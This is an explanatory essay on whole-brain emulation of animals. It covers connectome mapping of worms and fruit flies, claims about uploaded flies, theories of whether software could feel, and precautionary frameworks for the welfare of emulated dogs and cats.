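# The ethics of creating emulated dogs, cats and other animals with limited cognitive capacities

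## What is an emulated dog or cat, and how close is anyone to making one?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology that would use software to reproduce the causal structure of a particular brain closely enough to do what that brain does. An emulated dog would be a running emulation of one individual dog's brain, connected to a virtual or robotic body so that it could see, move and respond. Scientists want emulations mainly for research, because an accurate copy of a brain would let them run some experiments in software before trying them on living animals. Some also hope to copy human minds, and animals come first because their brains are smaller. Nobody has yet emulated a mammal, so the moral questions about an emulated dog or cat concern what would follow if somebody made one.

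A being has moral status, or is a "moral patient", when it matters morally for its own sake, so that a person can wrong it and not just its owner. A living dog is a moral patient on most modern views. Scratching a parked car may wrong its owner, but it doesn't wrong the car. Sentience means the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain or the comfort of a warm bed. Cognitive capacity covers abilities like memory, planning, self-awareness and language. An animal or machine may have one without much of the other. A newborn puppy presumably feels cold and hunger before it can plan anything, while a chess program plans well but gives no sign of feeling. Whether software could be sentient at all is contested, and the answer depends partly on the kind of software.

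### Scan, model, run

Making an emulated cat would take three steps, and the first is to scan the brain of a source animal, the living cat that the emulation copies. Present methods would kill the cat. *Муха на экране* ("A Fly on the Screen"), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант, describes how laboratories scan fly brains. They fix the brain chemically, embed it in resin, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and photograph every section with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve fibre from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, the contact points where one neuron passes signals to another.

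The second step turns the map into a model. A connectome is a static diagram, so modelers must add rules for how strongly one neuron's signal affects the next, how quickly that effect fades, how much input makes a neuron fire, and how connections change as the animal learns. Many of these rules have to come from other animals of the same species, because they can't be measured in a dead, sliced brain. In the third step, a computer runs the model, and whoever controls the hardware and software is the emulated animal's keeper. The computer advances every neuron by a small time step, sends motor signals to the body, feeds back what the body senses, and repeats.

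The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, defines an emulation in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* as an artificial system that reproduces all the relevant behaviours of another system by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* (2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses weather models and games console emulators to show how ordinary simulation differs from emulation. A weather model forecasts next week tolerably but then drifts away from the real weather because its approximations are coarse. A console emulator runs the old games correctly, including games its programmers never tried, because it reproduces the logic of the original processor. Nobody knows how much biological detail a brain emulation would need to be that reliable, though it probably would not need to model every ion channel (a pore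 that lets charged particles in and out of a cell).

A program can therefore behave like a dog without emulating one. Engineers could film thousands of dogs, train an artificial neural network to reproduce their movements, and produce a convincing virtual dog without copying any dog's brain. Something close to this exists for the fruit fly. At the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, Roman Vaxenburg and his colleagues combined an accurate model of the fly's outer skeleton with a physics simulator and a neural network, which they trained on recordings of real flies rather than copying from a fly's brain. Their virtual fly walks and flies along complex paths and steers by sight. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes it as the most realistic so far.

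Size does not make a simulation an emulation either. In November 2009, a team at IBM led by Dharmendra Modha reported that it had simulated about a billion neurons and ten trillion synapses on a Blue Gene supercomputer, more than the team attributed to a cat's cerebral cortex. Some newspapers took the phrase "cat-scale" to mean that a computer now thought like a cat. Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain Project in Lausanne, attacked IBM's claim in an angry public letter. The simulation was comparable to a cat's cortex in its number of parts but in little else. The IBM team used highly simplified neurons and generated the connections between them from general statistics about how cortex is wired, not from a scan of a cat. The network was therefore not a copy of any individual animal, and it had no body.

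The same gap exists in a more recent simulation at human scale. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to simulate 86 billion neurons, the number in a human brain. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one researcher's brain, at a resolution a million times coarser than the width of a cell. They also cut the number of synapses per neuron to a fifth or a tenth of the real figure. The model ran at 1/120th of natural speed and simulated about five minutes of biological time.

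### The worm and the fly

Work based on a real wiring map began with *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long with 302 neurons. Gerry Rubin, now a senior group leader at Janelia, was a graduate student at the Cambridge laboratory that did the mapping in the 1970s. He recalls in International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* that the group bought a large computer for the job, found after about two years that it was far too weak, and switched to photographic prints and coloured markers. The group published the diagram in 1986, but no one has yet completely emulated the worm. One reason is that worm neurons also influence one another outside their synapses, through chemicals that drift between cells. When experimenters record how activity spreads through a living worm, the anatomical map predicts it poorly.

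The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* is the next animal up with a map of its whole adult brain. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of one adult female, with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did the first tracing, and human proofreading took 33 person-years, according to the neuroscientist Mineault (2026) in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024), published the same month, describes a working model built from an earlier release of the map, with 127,400 neurons. Most later claims about "uploaded" flies rest on this model.

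The model follows two quantities for each neuron: its voltage *v*, and *g*, the input it is currently receiving.

dv/dt = (g − (v − v₀)) / T

dg/dt = −g / τ

Without input, the voltage returns to its resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts with a time constant T of 20 milliseconds. When an upstream neuron fires, *g* jumps after a delay of 1.8 milliseconds and then decays with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds. The jump is 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two cells, positive if the upstream neuron excites and negative if it inhibits. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, returns to rest and does not respond to input for 2.2 milliseconds. This is called a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, and it is about the simplest model of a neuron that a biologist would accept. With these values, a resting neuron fires only when about 160 excitatory synapses deliver a signal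 at once.

Very little of this came from the scanned fly. The scan supplied the wiring, meaning which neurons connect and how many times. A machine-learning system inferred each neuron's chemical transmitter, and hence the plus or minus sign, from how its synapses looked in the images. The voltages and time constants came from earlier experiments and models, and Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the brain the same ones. The only free parameter was the 0.275, which they set so that sugar-sensing neurons firing 100 times a second drove one feeding neuron to roughly 80 per cent of its maximum.

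They also assumed that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits, that neurons releasing dopamine or serotonin excite other neurons, and that no neuron fires unless something drives it. The model's behavior depends heavily on at least one of these assumptions. When they reversed the one about glutamate, bitter tastes stopped suppressing feeding in the model, although they do suppress it in real animals.

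The model is impressive because the team that built it also tested its predictions in living flies. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tubular mouthpart, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. In the model, switching on the sugar neurons made MN9 fire in every run. When the team shuffled the connection strengths at random, MN9 fired in only 1 run out of 100, so the result depends on the real wiring. The team then bred flies in which light switches on one chosen type of neuron, a technique called optogenetics, and tested 106 types from the feeding region of the brain. The model predicted that 11 of these types would move the proboscis, and 10 did. Of the 95 types predicted to have no effect, 4 moved it.

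Other predictions were about things nobody had known. A group of taste neurons called Ir94e was thought to attract flies to food. In the model these neurons suppressed feeding, though not enough to override a strong dose of sugar, and experiments on living flies showed the same. The model also predicted that a thirsty fly needs six particular neurons to reach for water, and silencing each one with light weakened the response for five of the six.

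The model's wrong predictions also point to what it leaves out. One neuron, Phantom, inhibits other neurons, but neurons in the model are silent by default, and inhibiting a silent neuron changes nothing. Another, Usnea, appears to work through neuropeptides, slow-acting signalling molecules that the model doesn't include. Of the 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiment, or 84 per cent excluding the optogenetic screen. That is a strong result for such a crude model, and it covers two behaviours, feeding and antennal grooming.

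### The fly that Eon Systems put in a body

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco start-up where Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly walking across sand, stopping to clean itself and eating a slice of banana, with an animation of flickering neurons beside it. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" and said that the company took seriously the possibility that the fly had experiences. Two days later the engineers gave a much more modest account of what they had built and how.

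Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes the system as a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons in the 2024 brain model, and activity spreads through the wiring. The software then reads a handful of output neurons: two for steering, one for forward speed, some for grooming, and MN9 for feeding. It uses their activity to command NeuroMechFly, a published virtual fly body with 87 joints. The body's movement changes what the fly senses next.

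The wiring thus contributes the link from a taste or a touch to the choice of what to do, and the engineers and their predecessors added the rest. The leg movements come from controllers trained beforehand to imitate real flies. The engineers chose by hand how much a given output neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. The software uses only a few of the more than a thousand descending neurons that carry signals from a living fly's brain to its body. Eon's own engineers describe the visual activity as "somewhat 'decorative'", since it hardly affects what the simulated fly does. Hunger and hormones are largely missing, and the simulated fly cannot form long-term memories because its connections cannot change.

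Press reports credit this work with 95 per cent accuracy but disagree about what the figure measures. The announcement reprinted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the 2024 model, which had no body, predicted motor behaviour with that accuracy. Gizmodo's *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind Uploading?*, citing Eon, says the figure measures how closely the virtual neurons' firing matches that of real neurons. That is hard to believe, because the model's developers warn that its absolute firing rates are probably wrong. The 2024 paper does not give 95 per cent as an overall score.

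The 95 per cent figure most likely comes from the optogenetic screen, where the model was right about 101 of 106 cell types. If so, it measures how often the model correctly predicted whether switching on one type of neuron would move a fly's proboscis. Most types do not move it, so predicting "no" every time would have scored 87 per cent on the same cells. Andregg's figure, "91% behavior accuracy", matches the share of all 164 predictions that proved correct. Neither percentage measures the accuracy of the fly in the video.

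The video itself is weak evidence, because walking and grooming are already built into the body. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points out that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the connectome and produce much the same video.

*The digital sphinx* (Tuthill et al., 2026) describes a University of Washington experiment that linked the worm's connectome to a virtual fly's body. The researchers fed the connectome sensations from the body and trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor neuron activity into movements of the fly's legs. The hybrid walked like a fly. A worm has no legs, and its whole nervous system contains fewer neurons than a fly uses to control its own, so the realistic gait can only have come from the trained network. Similarly, if an emulated dog fetched a stick and wagged its tail, it would remain doubtful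 that its brain worked like a real dog's until somebody had compared the activity in the two.

The Carboncopies Foundation asks for this kind of comparison. It considers an emulation successful when the emulated neurons fire in the same patterns and rhythms as the living animal's, including when the animal is doing nothing in particular. According to Троицкий вариант, Eon had published no peer-reviewed paper on the embodied fly as of mid-October 2026.

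One technical gap narrowed in 2026. The 2024 fruit fly map left out the ventral nerve cord, the insect's counterpart of a spinal cord, where some 15,000 neurons turn commands into coordinated steps. In June, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a map of the brain and cord together, with about 160,000 neurons (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). On 3 September, Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2026) published the first complete map of a male, with about 166,700 neurons and 124 million synapses, in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete Drosophila male central nervous system connectome*. Both teams claimed a first for a whole nervous system, but the June map came out earlier.

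To make the male map, researchers cut the nervous system into 66 pieces and kept seven electron microscopes running for a year, according to Innovate UK's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. A modeller can now follow a circuit from the eye to the motor neurons of the leg, and Mineault thinks this could change what simulations can do. But the map still lacks muscles, and most of the public demonstrations since its release put a trained controller on top of it, which raises the problem of the sphinx again.

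### Mouse, cat and dog

Every whole-brain map so far is of an animal with fewer neurons than a few cubic millimetres of mammalian cortex. Neuron counts for larger animals are estimates. Those for cats and dogs come from Suzana Herculano-Houzel's laboratory, which dissolves brain tissue and counts the cell nuclei in the suspension.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | Complete |
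| Fruit fly, brain only | 139,255 | Complete, 2024 |
| Fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | about 166,700 | Complete, 2026 |
| Mouse, brain | about 70 million | Parts only |
| Cat, brain | about 1.2 billion | None |
| Dog, brain | a little over 2 billion | None |

A mouse has about 500 times as many neurons as the fly brain. A cat has about 17 times as many as a mouse, and a dog has nearly twice as many as a cat. (How much such counts bear on an animal's moral weight is a separate dispute.)

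In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research charity, published estimates for a complete mouse connectome. Imaging would cost 200 to 300 million dollars and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years, and the images would fill some 500 petabytes. Human proofreading would cost a further 7 to 21 billion dollars. The project might take 17 years. In an Asimov Press essay that cites these figures, the writer, who had spent a year on a 175-page report about brain emulation, gives a far lower estimate of about 100 million dollars and five years.

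Three advances account for the difference. A swelling gel enlarges brain tissue twentyfold, so researchers can trace neurons with light microscopes. Protein "barcodes" from the non-profit E11 Bio give each neuron its own colour. A Google program called PATHFINDER does much of the proofreading that Wellcome had budgeted for people to do. The lower figure, between a seventieth and a two-hundredth of Wellcome's total, is one informed researcher's projection, and nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain at that price. It also covers only the map. The cost of imaging and tracing grows with the volume of tissue, and a cat's brain, at around 30 grams, is about seventy times heavier than a mouse's.

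Plans differ as much as the estimates do. Eon aims to emulate a mouse within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The scientists who mapped the male fly's nervous system plan to map larval zebrafish and adult *Danionella*, a tiny fish, next, and see mice as a more distant goal, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. The second timetable is easier to believe, because researchers have mapped the fly but still haven't finished emulating it.

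Even a perfect wiring map would not be enough to build an emulation. It shows how many synapses join two neurons, but not how strong each one is. Electron microscope images of the fly brain do not reveal gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells. They also capture a single moment, so they don't show how connections change with experience, or how hunger, sleepiness and sexual arousal alter an animal's response to the same smell. Eve Marder's work on the lobster showed decades ago that one small circuit can produce different rhythms depending on which chemicals reach it, even though its wiring stays the same.

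Modellers can recover some of what is missing. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues kept the wiring of the fly's visual system fixed and tuned the unknown values until the network could detect motion. They found that the network then predicted the activity of real neurons across about two dozen independent studies. This is good evidence that a connectome greatly narrows the possibilities.

A wiring map may constrain a model less for a dog than for a fly. Fly brains are much alike, and their wiring largely determines what they do, whereas Mineault notes that much of the function of the mammalian cortex comes from learning. A dog's knowledge of its name, its house and the people in it would lie largely in synapse strengths shaped by its own life. A model that replaced those strengths with one standard value, as the fly model does, might at best produce a generic dog rather than the source animal.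 So far, the most detailed mouse models cover single regions, such as a column of visual cortex with 50,000 neurons. Nobody has mapped the whole brain of a mouse, cat or dog, or emulated any mammal.

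## Could an emulated dog feel anything, and what should we assume while we cannot tell?

Many philosophers think that an accurate emulation of a dog would feel pain and pleasure much as the dog did. Their argument has four premises:

1. Dogs are sentient.
2. A dog's feelings depend on what happens in its brain.
3. A computer can reproduce those brain processes.
4. Any system with the right organisation has the feelings, whatever its material.

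Few scientists now dispute that dogs are sentient. A dog with a broken leg keeps weight off the leg and loses interest in food, but settles down when a vet gives it an opioid. Its pain pathways also closely resemble a human's. The evidence that feeling depends on the brain is nearly as strong. Anaesthetics that change how neurons signal can abolish pain, and damage to particular brain regions removes particular kinds of experience. People who think that an immaterial soul does the feeling can reject this link between feeling and the brain. But a philosopher who thinks that experience is something beyond the physical brain can still accept it, if laws of nature tie each experience to a brain process.

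The claim about computers is a little less settled. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness depends on quantum effects that no computation could reproduce, though few neuroscientists agree with him. Ordinary equations describe the electrical behaviour of neurons fairly well, and a computer can solve them with errors smaller than the random variation in a living brain.

Most of the dispute is about the last premise, which is a form of functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. In 2013, Tyler Bancroft defended applying this view to brain simulations, using a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers. Suppose surgeons replace one of your neurons with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the neighbouring neurons carry on as before. The surgeons then replace your other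 neurons one by one until your whole brain is silicon. You behave the same way throughout, because your muscles receive the same signals.

If the silicon brain feels nothing, your experience must have either vanished all at once or faded during the operation. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full mental life and none. If your experience faded, then halfway through you would sincerely complain of agonising toothache while feeling only a faint twinge, even though you were attentive and thinking clearly. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe and concludes that the experience probably stays. Bancroft infers that if a detailed simulation could work just as an organic brain does, "we must consider extending protections against suffering to simulations".

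The thought experiment works less well for a dog than for a person. The idea that experience would fade seems absurd in the human case because the patient would be so badly wrong about their own pain. A dog probably has few beliefs about its experiences, so it could lose the experiences without being wrong about anything. A functionalist therefore has to show first that chips preserve experience in people, then extend the conclusion to dogs because their neurons work the same way. That extension is reasonable, since it would be odd if chips preserved pain in people but destroyed it in dogs.

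The gap between chips and software is more serious. The chips in the story are separate physical objects that act on one another, like neurons. In an emulation, far fewer processors take turns updating a long list of numbers. Functionalists reply that the pattern of causes survives, because changing one neuron's number still changes the numbers for the neurons it connects to. Some of their opponents deny that the pattern survives.

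### Three reasons for doubt

Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and more*, accepts functionalism for some mental states, such as beliefs, but calls extending it to experience and motivation "much more tenuous". For example, perception causes the belief that it is raining. That belief combines with your wish to stay dry to make you pick up an umbrella, and you can draw conclusions from it. If a state did all of that, it is hard to see what more it would need to be a belief. Seeing green seems different, because there is also what green looks like. Mandelbaum favours a biological theory of consciousness. Sentience is a matter of experience, so his doubts about functionalism apply to it.

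A functionalist can reply that pain resembles belief more than green does. Injury causes pain, and pain interrupts whatever the animal is doing, makes it move away from the source and leads it to learn to avoid that source in future. A state that did none of this would hardly be pain. Mandelbaum could answer that a system might do all of it without hurting, and the two sides would then mostly be reporting different intuitions.

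On one reconstruction, Mandelbaum's case for biology starts from "phenomenal overflow", the idea that people experience more than they can report. In experiments that George Sperling published in 1960, volunteers saw a grid of twelve letters for a twentieth of a second and could name only four or five. But if a tone just after the grid vanished indicated which row to name, they got most of that row right, whichever row it was. The philosopher Ned Block concludes that they had experienced nearly all the letters, so experience cannot simply be information available for thought and speech.

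If Block is right, an emulation would still copy both the processes that produce reports and the activity in the visual areas that briefly held all twelve letters. A functionalist can identify the experience with that activity. Overflow is therefore a problem for some functionalist theories, but it gives little reason to think that a complete emulation would feel nothing.

Mandelbaum's argument about how much detail a copy needs is stronger. If a copy had to reproduce the brain molecule by molecule, it would take far too much information to be practical soon. That would make a sentient emulation harder to build, but it doesn't show that one would feel nothing if somebody built it. Mandelbaum also thinks it would pose little difficulty if minds need bodies, because supplying a virtual body and surroundings is easy compared with copying a brain.

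The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory leads to a different objection. It holds that consciousness depends on how strongly the physical parts of a system influence one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Tononi calls the measure of this Φ (phi). The neurons of the cortex affect one another in dense loops, so Φ is high. In an ordinary computer each transistor affects only a few others, and Tononi and his colleague Christof Koch argue that Φ stays very low whatever program is running. If they are right, an emulated dog on such a machine would whine and limp without feeling anything, though the same emulation might feel if it ran on chips whose physical circuits were laid out like neurons.

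Adrien Doerig and colleagues replied in 2019 that for any network with loops, engineers could in principle build one without loops that gives the same outputs for the same inputs over a fixed period. The second network would have a Φ of zero. Integrated information theory therefore implies that only the first would be conscious, yet no behavioural test could tell them apart. The reply is good, but most functionalists can't use it freely, because they too think that internal organisation matters as well as behaviour. Direct experiments have not settled the question. In 2025 *Nature* published a large collaboration's test of integrated information theory against a leading functionalist rival, and the data conflicted with some predictions of both.

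The last group of doubters think that feeling needs living tissue. Mac Shine, a neurobiologist at the University of Sydney, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that neurons are living cells with DNA and organelles, and so far more than nodes in a network. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar distinguishes two ways living tissue could matter. The philosopher Rosa Cao argues that only biological material can do the functional work a mind requires. Block thinks that biology contributes something to consciousness besides its functional work. He points out that information processing in every system we are sure is sentient works mainly by turning electrical signals into chemical ones and back.

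Researchers could test Cao's view. If a neuron's metabolism or the electric fields around it affect how the animal thinks and acts, an emulation without them will differ measurably from the animal. Modellers could then try to add what is missing, but if they never succeed, there will be no accurate emulation to worry about.

Comparing the emulation's signals with the dog's cannot test Block's view, because he holds that the two could match in every signal and the emulation could still lack feeling. People often defend this idea by saying that a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists answer that a simulated calculator really does add. No one has found an experiment that would settle whether pain is more like rain or more like addition.

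Pelczar arranges the main views by how much they require for something to have a mind. Behaviourism is the most permissive, requiring only that it behave exactly like a creature with a mind. Pelczar defends an only slightly stricter view, on which a brain's inputs and outputs matter but the wiring between them does not. The table applies these views and integrated information theory to an emulated dog and to a virtual dog that engineers have trained to imitate films of real dogs.

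| View | What feeling depends on | Accurate emulation, ordinary computer | Trained imitation, ordinary computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | How the animal is disposed to behave | Feels | Feels, if the imitation is complete |
| Input-output functionalism | How the brain's outputs depend on its inputs | Feels | Feels, if the inputs and outputs match a dog's |
| Mainstream functionalism | Detailed organisation throughout the brain | Feels | Probably does not |
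| Integrated information theory | Physical structure of the hardware | Does not feel | Does not feel |
| Need for living tissue | Biology | Does not feel | Does not feel |

Pelczar describes mainstream functionalism as the dominant view today and says that few people think feeling requires living tissue. A view's popularity among philosophers is weak evidence about whether an emulated dog would feel anything. Still, it would be overconfident to assign a probability near zero or near one to an accurate emulation feeling something.

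### What an observer could look for

In June 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, told the *Washington Post* that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, saying he knew a person when he talked to one. His conversations with LaMDA were weak evidence of this, because it had learned from a huge amount of human writing, which is full of people describing their feelings. A program trained on such text will produce convincing sentences about loneliness or fear whether or not it has ever felt either.

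An emulated dog's whimper would be better evidence of pain than a chatbot's complaint, because nobody would have trained the dog to whimper. It would whimper because the software reproduced the processes that made the source animal whimper. *Can software suffer?* (2014) quotes the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg's definition of an emulation as having an internal causal structure "essentially the same" as the original brain's. If pain is part of what makes a living dog whimper, then the emulation contains a counterpart of that pain, and the remaining question is whether the counterpart hurts. We can't infer that a chatbot has such a counterpart from its complaints.

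The advantage shrinks whenever engineers fill gaps in the copy with trained parts, as they did for the virtual fly's legs. If an emulated dog limped because its controller had learned from videos of injured dogs, the limp would be almost no evidence of pain. Anyone judging an emulation will therefore need a record of which parts came from the source animal.

An emulated dog would be harder to judge than an emulated person because it could not describe what it felt. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests that we may have to build a human emulation and ask it whether it feels conscious and is in pain. Its answer would not settle the question, because a perfect functional copy of a person would say "yes" for the same computational reasons whether or not functionalism was true. Reports would be more useful if the copy was slightly wrong. A human emulation could complain that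 food had lost its taste or that its left arm burned all the time, whereas an emulated dog with the same fault might only become quiet.

Observers would have to rely on other signs, the most basic being whether activity inside the emulation matches recordings from living dogs. Sandberg said in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain* that if the electrical activity looked nothing like the real animal's, this would suggest the simulation wasn't close at all. Researchers could compare activity in the emulation and in a living dog as each sleeps, smells food, hurts a paw and recovers. They should include situations they didn't use to tune the model, since almost any model can be made to fit the data used to build it.

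Seizure-like activity is harder to interpret. People usually lose consciousness when a seizure spreads through the whole brain, and Sandberg thinks similar activity in software would also suggest that nobody was conscious. But he adds that such a simulation is getting closer to something worrying. A model that can have a seizure may already resemble a brain in important ways, and it may be conscious before or after the seizure, even if not during it.

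Painkillers would provide a more specific test. In a living dog, morphine acts on particular receptors and quietens the neurons that carry them. A modeller could make the same change to the corresponding simulated neurons and see whether the emulated dog stopped guarding its paw. Animals also seek out relief. T. C. Danbury and colleagues found in 2000 that lame chickens ate more of a feed containing a painkiller than healthy ones did, and that the lamest birds ate the most. If an emulated dog learned to return to the place where it received virtual morphine, but only when injured, that would be good evidence that the emulation had reproduced the part of pain that motivates animals. The test would show nothing if the programmers had written a rule that morphine reduces limping.

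Hermit crabs have passed a related test. They tolerate a stronger electric shock before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the quality of the shell. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2026), in *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, object that a chess program also weighs losing a bishop against controlling the board, presumably without feeling anything. The objection applies to all these tests. They can show that an emulation shares the mechanisms behind a dog's pain, and someone who already accepts functionalism should then conclude that it probably feels, but someone who thinks that feeling requires living cells can reasonably remain unconvinced. Carboncopies likewise acknowledges that the criteria for a successful emulation depend heavily on assumptions about the philosophy of mind.

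### Treating the copy like the dog

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) describes the moral status of animal emulations as uncertain. Sandberg's answer is the principle of analogy, which he proposed in a paper on how to treat virtual animals. As quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, the principle is to suppose that an emulation "could have the same mental properties" as the animal it copies, and to act accordingly. By this principle, pinching an emulated mouse's tail would be cruel if doing the same to a living mouse would be.

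He told Live Science that people will probably never agree on whether software can suffer, and that there is no easy way to prove it. A laboratory that protects an emulated dog that feels nothing wastes some time and money, but one that fails to protect a dog that does feel may torture an animal without knowing. He would rather risk the first mistake because the second is much worse.

Sandberg would treat an emulation like the corresponding animal only "absent countervailing evidence", such as the mismatched electrical activity described above. This rule gives an emulated dog no more protection than a living dog gets. Where the law allows painful experiments on dogs, the rule would allow the same experiments on emulated ones, and it would do little to protect an emulated worm.

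In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, sets out a broader framework that covers animals, human patients and AI. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that policymakers would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough to show what might harm the system and how to prevent it. His candidates include all adult vertebrates, adult insects, and AI systems with certain computational features that functionalist theories link to sentience.

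An accurate emulation of a dog should qualify, because it would copy whatever relevant features the dog's brain has. It would meet the second condition more easily than a chatbot would, because vets know a great deal about what is bad for dogs, while nobody knows what would be bad for a chatbot.

Birch thinks it is reckless or negligent to create a risk of suffering for any sentience candidate without considering which precautions would be proportionate. He would leave that judgment to panels of ordinary citizens, who would hear from experts and then ask whether a precaution was permissible in principle, adequate, reasonably necessary and consistent with other policies. A panel might decide that an emulated dog should have painkillers but not all the legal protections of a living one. Under the principle of analogy, the keeper would have to treat the emulation like a living dog unless they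 found evidence that justified giving it less.

Birch's approach is more flexible but gives laboratories less immediate guidance. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong object that it depends entirely on what counts as proportionate, which Birch mostly leaves to the panels. They also doubt that panels of 150 to 450 people could master such technical disputes or would often rule against human interests. Sandberg's rule is cruder but easier to follow, because laboratories already have welfare rules for dogs. It makes sense to use Sandberg's rule as the default for accurate emulations and a process like Birch's for copies whose accuracy is in doubt.

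### What a 10 per cent chance is worth

Suppose the scientists running an emulated dog think there is about a 10 per cent chance that it feels anything. They might be 99 per cent sure that living dogs are sentient, give functionalism a 40 per cent chance of being right, and give their emulation a 25 per cent chance of capturing the relevant organisation if functionalism is right. Multiplying the three gives 9.9 per cent. These figures are invented, but breaking up the estimate shows what would change it. Better recordings could raise or lower the 25 per cent, but only an advance in the study of consciousness could change the 40 per cent much.

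Now suppose that they want to simulate an operation that would cause a living dog 100 units of suffering. Virtual painkillers would prevent all of it and cost the project the equivalent of 1 unit in extra work. The expected suffering without painkillers is

0.10 × 100 = 10 units,

so the painkillers are well worth using. More generally, a precaution is worth taking if *p* × *h* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the emulation feels, *h* is the harm if it does, and *c* is the cost of preventing it. With a harm of 100 and a cost of 1, any chance above 1 per cent is enough.

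The answer changes if the painkillers would spoil the experiment, a loss of 40 units. The expected harm is still only 10, so going ahead without them has the higher expected value. A keeper who treated the emulation exactly like a living dog would weigh the loss of 40 against a harm of 100, and would use the painkillers or cancel the experiment. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong call a rule distinctively precautionary only when it can conflict with expected value in this way. In their example, a cautious person gives up 10 units to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing 500, though the expected loss is only 5. They find it unclear whether Birch wants to go that far, but Sandberg's rule, read literally, does.

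Read literally, Sandberg's principle gives the scientists no welfare reason to use an emulated dog instead of a living one, because they must treat the two alike. Yet operating without pain relief causes 99 units of expected suffering in a real dog and about 10 in the emulation, which seems an excellent reason to use the emulation. Ignoring that difference would defeat one of the main purposes of emulating animals, and Sandberg does not want to end such experiments. His principle works better as a rule for looking after an emulated dog that already exists than as a way of weighing its interests against a living dog's.

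Protecting software that feels nothing can do harm. Researchers might abandon a useful experiment or, worse, go back to living animals because the rules for emulations are just as strict. Someone might rescue a server from a fire instead of a living dog. Birch argues that wrongly denying sentience tends to do terrible harm, whereas the harm from wrongly attributing it is often less serious and easier to control. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong reply that we can't know which error does more harm overall without some idea of how often we would make each one. They also count restrictions on people's freedom as a harm. Birch's argument is still convincing for easy measures such as painkillers, but it is much weaker for measures that would stop the research or put living animals at risk.

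The principle of analogy works best when there is a clear original. It is not obvious how to apply it to a poor copy, such as one simulated region of a dog's cortex or a whole brain with a tenth of the right connections. The number of neurons is a poor guide. Sandberg has worried about CyberChild, a simulated infant with just 21 neurons in each of its brain regions, because the regions formed a fairly complete organism. A far larger simulation of generic cortex may be less like an animal. Researchers also disagree about which parts of the brain matter for consciousness. Birch gives considerable weight to the midbrain, an old region deep in the brain, while others emphasize the connections between widespread areas of the cortex. On Birch's view, a modest midbrain model with a body might deserve more caution than a huge simulated cortex without one.

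A less accurate copy does not necessarily suffer less. A dog emulation with faulty pain circuits might feel nothing, or it might hurt all the time for no reason an observer could see. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* quotes the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who argues against making conscious machines, warning that the first ones would have all kinds of deficits and would feel them. If a copy is inaccurate, we should therefore be less confident that it feels as the dog did, but we should also look for a wider range of signs of suffering.

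Other critics distrust the multiplication itself. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that if each of the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects had a millionth of a human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests would vastly outweigh those of humanity. Even with only a 10 per cent chance that insects feel anything, they would outweigh people by about a hundred to one. One of the two is tempted to accept that humans deserve much less priority than they get, while the other is more inclined to reject or qualify any ethical principle that leads to that conclusion. The same calculation could apply to enormous numbers of very simple simulations, each with a tiny chance of feeling.

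The example of the emulated dog doesn't depend on numbers like these, since a 10 per cent chance is not tiny and the harm is a single dog's pain. Its main weakness is that the 10 per cent is a rough estimate, and another careful person might have said 3 or 30. The sensible response is to rely on conclusions that hold across that range. Painkillers that impose a burden of 1 unit are worth giving whether the chance is 3 or 30 per cent, while a burden of 40 units would rule them out in both cases, unless one accepts a stricter form of precaution.

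### The virtual flies of 2026

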